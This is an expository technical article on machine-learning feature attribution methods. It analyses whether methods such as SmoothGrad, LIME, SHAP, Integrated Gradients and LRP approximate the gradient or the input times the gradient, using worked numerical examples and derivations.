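# Sorting attribution methods by what they approximate: the gradient, or the input times the gradient

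## What attribution methods do, and the proposal to sort them into two groups

To explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model, an attribution method gives each feature of the input a score for its part in that output. The list of scores is called the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as a vector with one real number per input feature, which divides the credit or blame for a prediction among the features.

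Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) suggested that the better-behaved ones fall into two groups, those that approximate the model's gradient and those that approximate the input multiplied by the gradient. The suggestion is one sentence in an appendix, but if it is right, it makes the field much simpler.

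### Scores for a photograph and for a table row

In a photograph, the features are the pixels, and software can overlay their scores on the image as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A saliency map with high scores on the snow reveals this reliance, which the classifier's accuracy alone would not have shown.

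In a table, the features are the columns. For example, a made-up model might price flats, in thousands of euros, as 3 × area − 1 × age + 50. It would price an 80-square-metre flat that is 20 years old at 270. An attribution for this row gives one score to the area and one to the age, and there is more than one sensible way to choose these scores.

An attribution always explains one number, an output of the model. The flat model has only one output. A classifier has a score for every class, called a logit, and a final step (usually the softmax function) turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers usually explain the logit of one class rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, the probability of "wolf" also rises when the logit for "husky" falls.

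The partial derivative of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all partial derivatives at the given input. For the flat, the gradient is (3, −1), so one more square metre adds 3,000 euros and one more year subtracts 1,000. Each number measures sensitivity, in output units per unit of the feature.

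The flat model is linear, so its gradient is the same for every flat, whereas a neural network's gradient varies from input to input. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in the literature on these methods is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

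Backpropagation computes the gradient of such a network by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through if the unit received a positive value and becomes zero if it received a negative one. A single backward pass yields every partial derivative. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods that alter the features and watch the output need a number of model runs that grows with the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features.

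The input times the gradient is each feature's value multiplied by its partial derivative. For the flat this is (240, −20), in thousands of euros. These numbers are contributions, the amounts of the output attributed to each feature. They sum to 220, which is the price of 270 minus the 50 that the model returns for a flat with no area and no age. That second flat is the baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of features. Scores satisfy completeness when they sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

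Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution, even when the model and the input stay the same. Suppose the baseline is now an average flat of 60 square metres and 30 years, which the model prices at 200. The attribution to area is then 20 × 3 = 60, and the attribution to age is (−10) × (−1) = 10. Age's attribution has changed from −20 to 10 because this flat is newer than the average one.

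Common baselines, according to Sarpong and Commey, include the all-zero input, the mean of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of an image. Adebayo and colleagues used a baseline with every pixel at its lowest possible value, which is usually a black image, and conceded that the choice was controversial. A black image can differ from the all-zero input, because when software scales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, black is −1 and zero is mid-grey.

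### The ten methods

The proposal concerns ten methods, if one counts the two quantities that the others are said to approximate.

- The gradient, used as it stands, is the oldest of them. Some authors drop its signs and keep only the sizes.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times over and averages the gradients at the noisy copies.
- VarGrad takes the variance of those noisy gradients instead of their average.
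- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) perturbs the input, records what the model returns and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the scores.
- SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimates Shapley values, a notion from game theory: the change in output when a feature joins a set of other features, averaged over the possible sets.
- Input times gradient multiplies each feature's value by its partial derivative.
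- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Expected Gradients runs Integrated Gradients from many baselines, typically training examples, and averages the results.
- LRP-Z is a rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and passes it back through the network as a quantity called relevance. The rule shares out a unit's relevance in proportion to each weighted input.
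- LRP-ε, or LRP-EPS in some papers and software, is LRP-Z with a small constant ε in the denominator, which guards against division by nearly zero.

In the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues write the input times the gradient with an absolute value around the gradient. The usual definition keeps the sign, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) makes explicit. Without the sign, the age of the flat would score +20 and the two scores would sum to 260, which does not correspond to any quantity in the model. From here on, "input times gradient" means the signed version.

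Attribution methods also apply to data other than photographs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME to tables. Researchers who study the internals of language models also use input times gradient, which they call attribution patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes attribution patching as a rediscovery of the older method.

### The proposal and its purpose

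Adebayo, Muelly, Liccardi and Kim studied which attribution methods help people find faults in image classifiers. Their main comparisons cover fifteen methods, which were too many for the study they also ran with 54 people. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers, and used attributions to judge whether a model was fit for sale.

To shorten the list, they used a weight randomization test, which checks whether an attribution changes when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. Among the methods that did better, they observed two groups. The gradient group contains the gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, plus LIME and SHAP, which they describe as methods "that approximate the gradient". The product group contains Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, LRP-ε and LRP-Z, which they say approximate the input times the gradient.

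Adebayo and colleagues then picked the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for the study. They chose the gradient because it applies very broadly and other methods derive from it, Integrated Gradients because it had been used in model debugging, and SmoothGrad because it had held up well in earlier work on deliberately manipulating explanations. They add that the three allow them to characterize the important classes of method. Participants therefore saw two methods from the gradient group and one from the product group, but not LIME, SHAP or LRP.

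This is a modest use of the grouping, and the paper's support for it is uneven. The paper states, with a citation, that LRP-Z equals the input times the gradient on a network whose activations are all ReLUs. It also remarks that, on tabular data, LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model with high probability. Those coefficients are the model's gradient, so the remark is relevant, but the paper's experiments applied LIME to a deep network, with images cut into 50 segments. For SHAP, the paper notes a similarity to LIME and a connection with Shapley values, neither of which shows that SHAP approximates the gradient.

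Expected Gradients is also an odd entry because the paper's randomization test used VGG-16, a large image network, and the authors left Expected Gradients out of their VGG-16 experiments as it needed too much computation. Its place among the better performers presumably rests on another experiment or on its similarity to Integrated Gradients.

The four researchers who proposed the grouping did not consistently use it in later work either. Three of them worked on *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether explanations reveal a model's reliance on misleading cues. The team chose four attribution methods by their rank in one of the 2020 tests. One of the four, Guided Backpropagation, belongs to neither group.

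### Sorting by computation

The main text of the 2020 paper sorts the same methods instead by how a program computes the scores. "Gradient and variants" covers methods that use ordinary gradients. "Surrogate approaches" fit a simple function to the model near the input and take the scores from that function. "Modified back-propagation" changes the rules of the backward pass and includes both LRP and Guided Backpropagation. The table compares the two sortings.

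| Method | Class by computation | Group by quantity approximated |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient and variants | Gradient group (the target itself) |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient and variants | Gradient group |
| VarGrad | Gradient and variants | Gradient group |
| LIME | Surrogate | Gradient group |
| SHAP | Surrogate | Gradient group |
| Input times gradient | Gradient and variants | Product group (the target itself) |
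| Integrated Gradients | Gradient and variants | Product group |
| Expected Gradients | Gradient and variants | Product group |
| LRP-ε | Modified back-propagation | Product group |
| LRP-Z | Modified back-propagation | Product group |

Several methods are grouped differently when sorted by the quantity they approximate instead of by how they are computed. Expected Gradients is grouped with LRP instead of SmoothGrad, and LRP-ε with Integrated Gradients instead of Guided Backpropagation. LIME is grouped with the gradient, although it never computes a derivative.

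Researchers more often sort attribution methods by how they compute scores, but they disagree about the families. Wang and colleagues list LRP under decomposition, while *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) counts it as gradient-based, alongside SmoothGrad. Zhang and colleagues place SHAP under perturbation and LIME under linear approximation, while *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) puts both under perturbation. None of these classifications is wrong, because a method can fit more than one family. LIME, for example, perturbs the input and also fits a linear model, as Zhang and colleagues note. These labels are useful to someone who has to run a method, since LIME needs only a model's outputs while backpropagation needs access to its internals. However, they are a poor guide to whether two methods will return similar scores.

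An older division comes closer to the two groups. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) attributes it to Ancona and colleagues, who separate sensitivity methods, which measure how strongly the output responds when a feature changes, from salience methods, which measure a feature's effect on the output compared with a baseline. Most of the 2020 grouping fits this division well enough, but SHAP does not. It assigns each feature a share of the output relative to a reference, which would put it with Integrated Gradients rather than the gradient. LIME may not fit either when it works by switching parts of an image on and off.

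### What a sound grouping would be good for

If the methods in a group return nearly the same scores, one can replace another. For example, a method that needs less computation could have replaced Expected Gradients on VGG-16. Findings about one method would also be evidence about the others. Researchers could learn something about LRP-ε from a user study of Integrated Gradients, and a fault found in one method would be a reason to suspect it in the rest of the group. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) makes this kind of inference, suggesting that if common methods behave like input times gradient on deep ReLU networks, they may share its known weaknesses, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector.

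A sound grouping would also make disagreements between methods predictable. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both put the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Someone with two conflicting heat maps would want to know whether one method has failed or the two measure different things. If one map approximates the gradient and the other the input times the gradient, a conflict is expected and doesn't mean that either map is faulty.

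The sorting depends on what "approximate" means. Two methods may return identical scores on every network of a certain kind, as is claimed for LRP-Z and input times gradient on ReLU networks. One method may approach another as a setting shrinks, as SmoothGrad approaches the gradient when the noise goes to zero at a point where the gradient is continuous. Or the scores may only have correlated on the networks tested, which is a much weaker relationship and may not hold for other architectures. Sorting a method therefore requires specifying what it approximates and under which conditions on the network, the baseline and the method's own settings.

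## The gradient and the input times the gradient answer different questions

The gradient of an output f gives feature i the score ∂f/∂xi, while the input times the gradient gives it xi · ∂f/∂xi. The extra factor xi can reverse the ranking of features.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. Now suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The products are 105,000 and 10,000, and the first investment accounts for most of the final 115,000. (The paper prints the second product as 1,000, but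 its own total requires 10,000.)

Both rankings are correct, but sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and contributions for explaining where the capital came from. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities local attributions and contributions global attributions. Local attributions are useful, for example, for finding a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier fail, while global attributions measure the effect of a feature's presence. Ancona and colleagues also write that the two converge only when the model is linear. This is hard to reconcile with the investment example, where the model is linear but the rankings are opposite. Linearity does guarantee that multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives the feature's exact contribution relative to zero.

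In a nonlinear model the product is only an estimate. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early source for the method, describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way to zero, and the paper gives a small network where it does not. The network's output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0, and 0.1 when both are −1. At the second point a ReLU is inactive and both partial derivatives are zero. The gradient and the product both give each input a score of zero there, as they do wherever a model is locally flat, even though moving both inputs from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.4.

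### Four tests that tell them apart

Changing a feature's unit changes the gradient but not the input times the gradient. If we measured age in decades, the flat-price model from the previous section would become 3 × area − 10 × decades + 50, and its prices would stay the same. The gradient would change from (3, −1) to (3, −10), so age would now look like the more influential feature. The products would stay at 240 and −20, because the age value would shrink from 20 to 2 while its slope grew tenfold. In general, if c·xi replaces xi, the slope becomes (1/c) · ∂f/∂xi, and c cancels in the product. Comparing slopes therefore makes sense between the pixels of a greyscale image, which share a unit, but not between area in square metres and age in years.

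Another test is to shift a feature by a constant and adjust the bias so that the output stays the same. Suppose the model counts age from 30 years, so the 20-year-old flat has the value −10. The formula becomes 3 × area − age + 20, and the price is still 270. The gradient stays at (3, −1), but the product for age changes from −20 to 10. This is the same reversal that a change of baseline produced earlier, because zero now stands for an age of 30 years.

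Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on a classifier of handwritten digits with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1. A second had the same weights but took the images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Only the first-layer biases differed, by the amount needed to cancel the shift. Both networks returned the same output for every image, with an accuracy of 98.3%, and their gradients were identical, but their maps of input times gradient differed. The product must be zero wherever the input is 0, which is the black background in the first encoding and the fully white parts of the strokes in the second. The researchers also constructed a shift from a hand-drawn cat so that the product for a chosen digit would show the drawing.

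Kindermans and colleagues hold that a reliable method should pass this test, a requirement they call input invariance. One can object that the product measures contributions relative to zero, so black and white are different baselines with different correct answers. The objection is sound, but it only helps users who know how the software encoded the image, which a heat map does not show.

People often make both changes to a table at once by standardizing each column, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division changes the gradient, and the subtraction changes the product.

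A third test is to set a feature to zero, which makes the input times the gradient zero however large the gradient is. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the product can never highlight the ball. They also warn that multiplying by the image can add an edge to the map that isn't in the gradient, which makes the map look sharper but gives the viewer no information about the model.

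For some data, a score of zero is desirable. Shrikumar and colleagues apply the product to DNA, where each position is encoded as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the others. The product keeps the slope for the letter that is present and discards the other three. Whether absence should count depends on the question. The lack of a lift may make a flat cheaper, but if the model encodes "no lift" as 0, the product attributes nothing to it.

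The last difference is whether the scores can be added up. The slopes of the flat-price model can't be, because one is in euros per square metre and another is in euros per year. On a greyscale image, the slopes sum to the rate at which the output changes as every pixel brightens equally, which is not an amount of output. The products of input and gradient are all in output units, and for some networks they sum exactly to the output.

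### Euler's theorem and the effect of biases

A ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous of degree one, which means that f(t·x) = t·f(x) for every positive t. Multiplying the input by t multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by t. Since ReLU(t·z) = t·ReLU(z), that layer's outputs are also multiplied by t, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions follows in two steps. Differentiate both sides with respect to t. By the chain rule, the left side becomes the sum over all features of xi times ∂f/∂xi, with the derivatives taken at t·x, while the right side becomes f(x). Then set t = 1:

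x1 · ∂f/∂x1 + … + xn · ∂f/∂xn = f(x)

The theorem requires the derivatives to exist at x, which they do unless some ReLU receives exactly zero. It applies to a logit but not to a softmax probability, because softmax is not homogeneous. Srinivas and Fleuret state the result for ReLU networks in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019).

In a ReLU network without biases, the products of input and gradient sum to the output. The network returns 0 for an all-zero input, so the products satisfy completeness with zero as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey write that input times gradient is complete only when the model is linear. This condition is too strict, because a ReLU network without biases is usually nonlinear.

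Most trained networks do have biases, and these break the proportionality. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the result by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Multiplying the inputs and the biases by t together again multiplies the output by t, and the same argument gives

f(x) = sum of xi · ∂f/∂xi + sum of bj · ∂f/∂bj

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. Biases are not features, so input times gradient leaves their share out.

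Wang and colleagues note that many ReLUs in deep networks are inactive, which shrinks the gradient, and that the biases can then account for a substantial part of the output. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) gives the example of a gazelle photograph for which the image network VGG-16 gives the correct class a score of 23.7. Accounting for the whole score requires attributions to the biases as well as to the pixels.

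The missing share is the output minus the sum of the products. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) computes this difference separately for each class. It warns that the network must be in evaluation mode. Otherwise dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, would make the passes that compute the output and the gradient run on different networks.

### A small network worked by hand

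A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show most of these effects:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At the input (3, 1), the first unit receives 3 and the second receives 2. Both are active, and the output is 2·3 − 2 = 4. As long as both units stay active, the ReLUs have no effect and the output simplifies to x1 + 3·x2 − 2. The gradient is therefore (1, 3), and the input times the gradient is (3 × 1, 1 × 3) = (3, 3). The output is three times as sensitive to the second feature as to the first, but the two products are equal.

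The products sum to 6, while the output is 4. The bias accounts for the difference. Its value is −1 and the output changes by 2 per unit of bias, so it contributes −2. The output at the all-zero input is a different quantity, 2·ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0) = 0. Scores that are complete relative to zero would therefore have to sum to 4, so the products overshoot by 2.

Setting one feature to 0 at a time shows how well the input times the gradient estimates the effect of removing it. When x2 is set to 0, the output falls from 4 to 1, a drop of 3, which equals the product for x2. When x1 is set to 0, the output falls from 4 to 0, a drop of 4, but the product for x1 is 3. The estimate is too low because the second unit switches off once x1 falls below 1, which raises the slope for x1 from 1 to 2.

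The shift test also applies here. If we measure x1 from 3, so that its value at this input is 0, the products become (0, 3) and the biases' share changes from −2 to 1. The output is still 4 and the gradient is still (1, 3). The shift only moves credit between the features and the biases, so an attribution that omits the biases shows only the change in the features' credit.

### Adding noise: SmoothGrad and VarGrad

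The noise in SmoothGrad is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging over noisy copies of the input because the raw gradient of an image classifier can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person. They found that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little difference. Adebayo and colleagues used 50 copies and 15% noise in the study that proposed the two groups.

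We can compute the average exactly for the example network. We set σ to 2, which is large for an input of (3, 1) but makes the effect visible. The first unit receives 3 plus the sum of two independent noise terms, which has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.83. The unit is active when this noise is above −3, which happens with probability 0.856. The second unit receives 2 plus noise with the same standard deviation, so it is active with probability 0.760. The average slope is 2 × 0.856 − 0.760, or about 0.95, for x1 and 2 × 0.856 + 0.760, or about 2.47, for x2.

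SmoothGrad's result of (0.95, 2.47) is fairly close to the gradient of (1, 3). With much less noise, the units rarely switch off and SmoothGrad matches the gradient almost exactly. With very large noise, each unit is active half the time and the scores approach (0.5, 1.5). SmoothGrad therefore approximates the gradient when σ is small compared with the distance to the nearest point where a unit switches.

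For larger σ, SmoothGrad is more accurately described as the exact gradient of a different model. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the gradients at the noisy inputs equals the gradient of the averaged output with respect to x. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, estimates this same gradient by regression.

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) concludes that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, but its analysis is compatible with the smoothing description. It expands the average as a series that begins with the gradient and continues with higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ. Gaussian smoothing of a sufficiently smooth function produces the same series. The series is less useful for a ReLU network, which is linear between its switching points. All the higher derivatives at (3, 1) are zero, so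 the series would predict a SmoothGrad of (1, 3) for any σ. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that networks are only piecewise smooth, but reply that a network can approximate a smooth function.

Noise also creates inputs that the model never receives in practice, such as pixels brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add their own noise to the map, in a proportion that reached about 12.6% in its experiment.

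*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad for any attribution method, not just the gradient. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad behaves like the method it averages. For example, averaged gradients pass the shift test, while averaged products of input and gradient fail it. SmoothGrad's group therefore depends on which method it averages. The 2020 grouping refers to the version that averages gradients.

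In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad, the variance of the noisy gradients, is zero however steep the model is. The flat model, for example, has the gradient (3, −1) and the VarGrad (0, 0). Adding a linear function to any model changes its gradient by a constant but does not change VarGrad. Seo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their series, which does not contain the gradient itself.

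VarGrad is computed from gradients, but it does not approximate the gradient. It measures how unstable the slope is, in squared units. On the example network with σ = 2, it returns about 0.68 for both features, although one feature's slope is three times the other's.

SmoothGrad squared has two definitions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, square each noisy gradient and then average the squares. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) cite that paper but average the gradients first and then square the result. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the 2018 version equals the 2020 version plus VarGrad. The table gives all these scores, with the flat model's prices in thousands of euros.

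| Score (noise with σ = 2) | Flat model (area, age) | Example network at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| Input times gradient | (240, −20) | (3, 3) |
| SmoothGrad | (3, −1) | (0.95, 2.47) |
| SmoothGrad squared, average first | (9, 1) | (0.90, 6.11) |
| SmoothGrad squared, square first | (9, 1) | (1.58, 6.78) |
| VarGrad | (0, 0) | (0.68, 0.68) |

The differences matter in practice. Hooker and colleagues replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with a constant value, in both the training and the test images. They then trained new networks on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, still reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad squared clearly beat the random choice. Plain SmoothGrad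 did worse than a single gradient, although it took 15 times the computation. VarGrad and SmoothGrad squared may have done well because of the variance they share, which carries no information about the average slope.

### What absolute values destroy

Smilkov and colleagues give a reason to drop the sign of the gradient for photographs. The gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, although both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. Handwritten digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class and the sign is worth keeping. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison because they cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

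With SmoothGrad, the order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Taking absolute values first keeps slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. On the example network, this raises the score for x1 from 0.95 to 1.17, because its slope is −1 in about 11% of the noisy copies and those now count as +1. Sarpong and Commey note that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

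Taking the absolute value of the gradient distorts the product more than it distorts the gradient alone. Suppose a pixel has the value −0.5 and the slope −2. Setting the pixel to zero would lower the output by about 1, so its contribution is +1. With the absolute value of the gradient, the score is −0.5 × 2 = −1, and evidence for the class appears as evidence against it. The score's sign then depends only on the sign of the pixel, and Euler's theorem no longer applies.

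This affects the product as Adebayo and colleagues write it, because they typically scale pixels to between −1 and 1, which makes negative values common. The formula is probably a notation error, since the equality with LRP-Z that they cite holds only for the signed version. They also put absolute value bars around the plain gradient but not around the gradients in SmoothGrad. Taken literally, their formulas for the three gradient-based methods in the gradient group would give (3, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 0) for the flat model, which is linear and should be the easiest case.

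## LIME and the gradient

LIME fits a linear model, whose coefficients are slopes. These approximate the gradient if the linear model's inputs are the feature values. If the inputs are instead switches that turn features on and off, as in the usual software for images, the coefficients are contributions.

### The procedure

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without access to its internals. It describes the input through on/off components that a person can follow, which may differ from the features the model uses. For a text, each component records whether a word is present. For a photograph, it records whether a superpixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, is visible or grey. LIME then takes four steps:

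1. Perturb the input by switching off a random selection of components.
2. Run the model on each perturbed input z and record the output f(z).
3. Weight each result by its closeness to the original input x. The weight is exp(−D(x, z)²/s²), where D is a distance and s, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g to the weighted results, with at most K nonzero coefficients. These coefficients are the scores.

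In one formula, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

sum over all z of weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros that produced z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for more than K nonzero coefficients. Solving this exactly would take too long, so they pick K components with the lasso, a regression that drives many coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by least squares. They explain the probability of a class, whereas gradient methods usually explain its logit.

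"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The paper also acknowledges that switching components on and off cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason.

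Later work uses the name LIME for procedures that differ in what the linear model receives:

- C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to continuous features and fits the linear model to the noisy values themselves.
- Tabular LIME, the default software for tables, cuts each feature into bins. The linear model receives a 1 if the perturbed value is in the same bin as the original value, and a 0 otherwise.
- Binary LIME switches features or image regions on and off, and the linear model receives the switches.

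### Why C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree

The best argument for placing LIME in the gradient group is a proof by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected output if both use the same noise. The proof is in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*.

C-LIME draws noisy copies a of the input from a normal distribution centred at x. The covariance matrix Σ describes the noise, and in the simplest case the noise in each feature is independent with variance σ². There is no kernel and no penalty. C-LIME simply chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the average of (f(a) − w·a − b)². The theorem states that

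expected C-LIME = expected SmoothGrad = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each noisy feature with the output. For independent noise, the score of feature i is cov(ai, f(a))/σ².

The C-LIME half of the proof uses ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x, where E denotes the average over the noise. Substituting this into the condition for w gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)). With a single feature, this is the usual regression slope, covariance divided by variance.

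The SmoothGrad half needs Stein's lemma, which states that cov(a, f(a)) = Σ · E[∇f(a)] when a is Gaussian with covariance Σ. The covariance between the features and the output therefore determines the average slope. The lemma gives an exact form to the intuition that if the output tends to be high when a feature is high, the function must rise on average.

For one feature, the lemma follows from integration by parts. The covariance is the integral of (a − x)·f(a)·p(a), where p is the normal density. Since p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ², the covariance equals −σ² times the integral of f(a)·p′(a). Moving the derivative from p to f gives σ² times the average of f′(a). The boundary terms vanish because the normal density shrinks faster than f grows.

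On the example network at (3, 1) with σ = 2, the covariances of the two noisy features with the output are about 3.80 and 9.89. Dividing by σ² = 4 gives (0.95, 2.47), the same scores SmoothGrad returned.

With small noise, both methods return the gradient. Close to x, a differentiable function is nearly f(x) + ∇f(x)·(a − x), and the covariance of a with this expression is Σ∇f(x). The factor Σ⁻¹ cancels Σ, leaving ∇f(x). On the example network, where the gradient is (1, 3), σ = 0.5 already gives (1.002, 2.998).

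The theorem still holds if one puts a Gaussian kernel back into C-LIME, weighting each sample a by exp(−‖a − x‖²/(2ν²)). Multiplying the noise density by this weight gives, up to a constant factor, another normal density centred at x with the smaller variance σ²ν²/(σ² + ν²), so the weighted fit is C-LIME with less noise.

Agarwal and colleagues show that a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, changes LIME's scores to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where λ is the penalty's strength and I is the identity matrix. With independent noise, every score shrinks by the factor σ²/(σ² + λ), so their ranking doesn't change. But if λ stays fixed while the noise shrinks, the scores approach zero instead of the gradient.

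Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, which is too broad, because integration by parts fails if the function jumps. For example, a model that returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero. At x = 0, C-LIME returns about 0.4/σ, because higher inputs tend to give higher outputs. Decision trees and random forests are made of such jumps, so only C-LIME measures their sensitivity.

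### How many samples C-LIME needs

The theorem concerns averages over infinitely many noisy copies. For a finite number n of copies, Agarwal and colleagues give conditions under which each method is within ε of its expected output with probability at least 1 − δ. C is an unspecified constant, d is the number of features, and G is the largest size of the gradient.

- For SmoothGrad, it is enough that n ≥ C · (G/ε)² · ln(d/δ).
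- For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, it is enough that n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ)/m², where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ².

The important difference is the factor d, the number of features. SmoothGrad gets a slope for every feature from each backward pass, while C-LIME gets a single number from each model run. C-LIME fits a linear model with d weights and a constant, so it needs at least d + 1 runs for a unique solution. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,529 runs.

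The researchers tested the theorem on three sets of tabular data: 1,000 simulated points with two features, 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features, and 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11. They trained a small neural network on each and added noise with σ = 1 to the standardized features. The two attributions grew closer as the number of noisy copies increased, and they agreed with about 100 copies. SmoothGrad converged faster and changed less between neighbouring inputs.

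Less noise also made the methods agree sooner, even though the bound for C-LIME grows without limit as σ goes to zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis, and the example network supports this explanation. As long as both units stay active, the network is exactly linear, and any three noisy copies that do not lie on one line determine the gradient without error.

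The theorem covers only one perturbation method, on continuous features, with Gaussian noise. It does not apply to versions of LIME that replace feature values with ones and zeros. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) therefore goes too far in concluding from the theorem that the difference between perturbation and gradient methods is, on average, not meaningful.

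### Bins: proportional to the gradient, feature by feature

Tabular LIME usually cuts each feature into four bins, with boundaries at the quartiles of the training data. To perturb a row, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from that bin. Each coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "the area is between 70 and 95 square metres", not to the area itself.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows, assuming a linear model, Gaussian data and a Gaussian kernel. Each coefficient approaches the feature's slope times a factor that does not depend on the model. They count this as good news because a feature the model does not use gets a score of zero, and they describe the coefficients as proportional to the gradient.

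However, the factor differs between features. It is the feature's weighted average inside the bin minus its weighted average outside. Suppose that, for the 80-square-metre flat from the earlier sections, sampled areas average 78 square metres inside the flat's bin and 58 outside, and sampled ages average 18 years inside and 34 outside. Tabular LIME would then return 3 × 20 = 60 for area and (−1) × (−16) = 16 for age, in thousands of euros. Age gets a positive score, as it did earlier with an average flat as the baseline.

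These scores are contributions relative to a baseline, the average flat in the other bins. Input times gradient is also "proportional to the gradient" in this loose sense, with xi as the factor for feature i. The result therefore doesn't justify putting tabular LIME in the gradient group. Agarwal and colleagues make a related point when they call this proportionality weaker than their own, in which all features share one factor.

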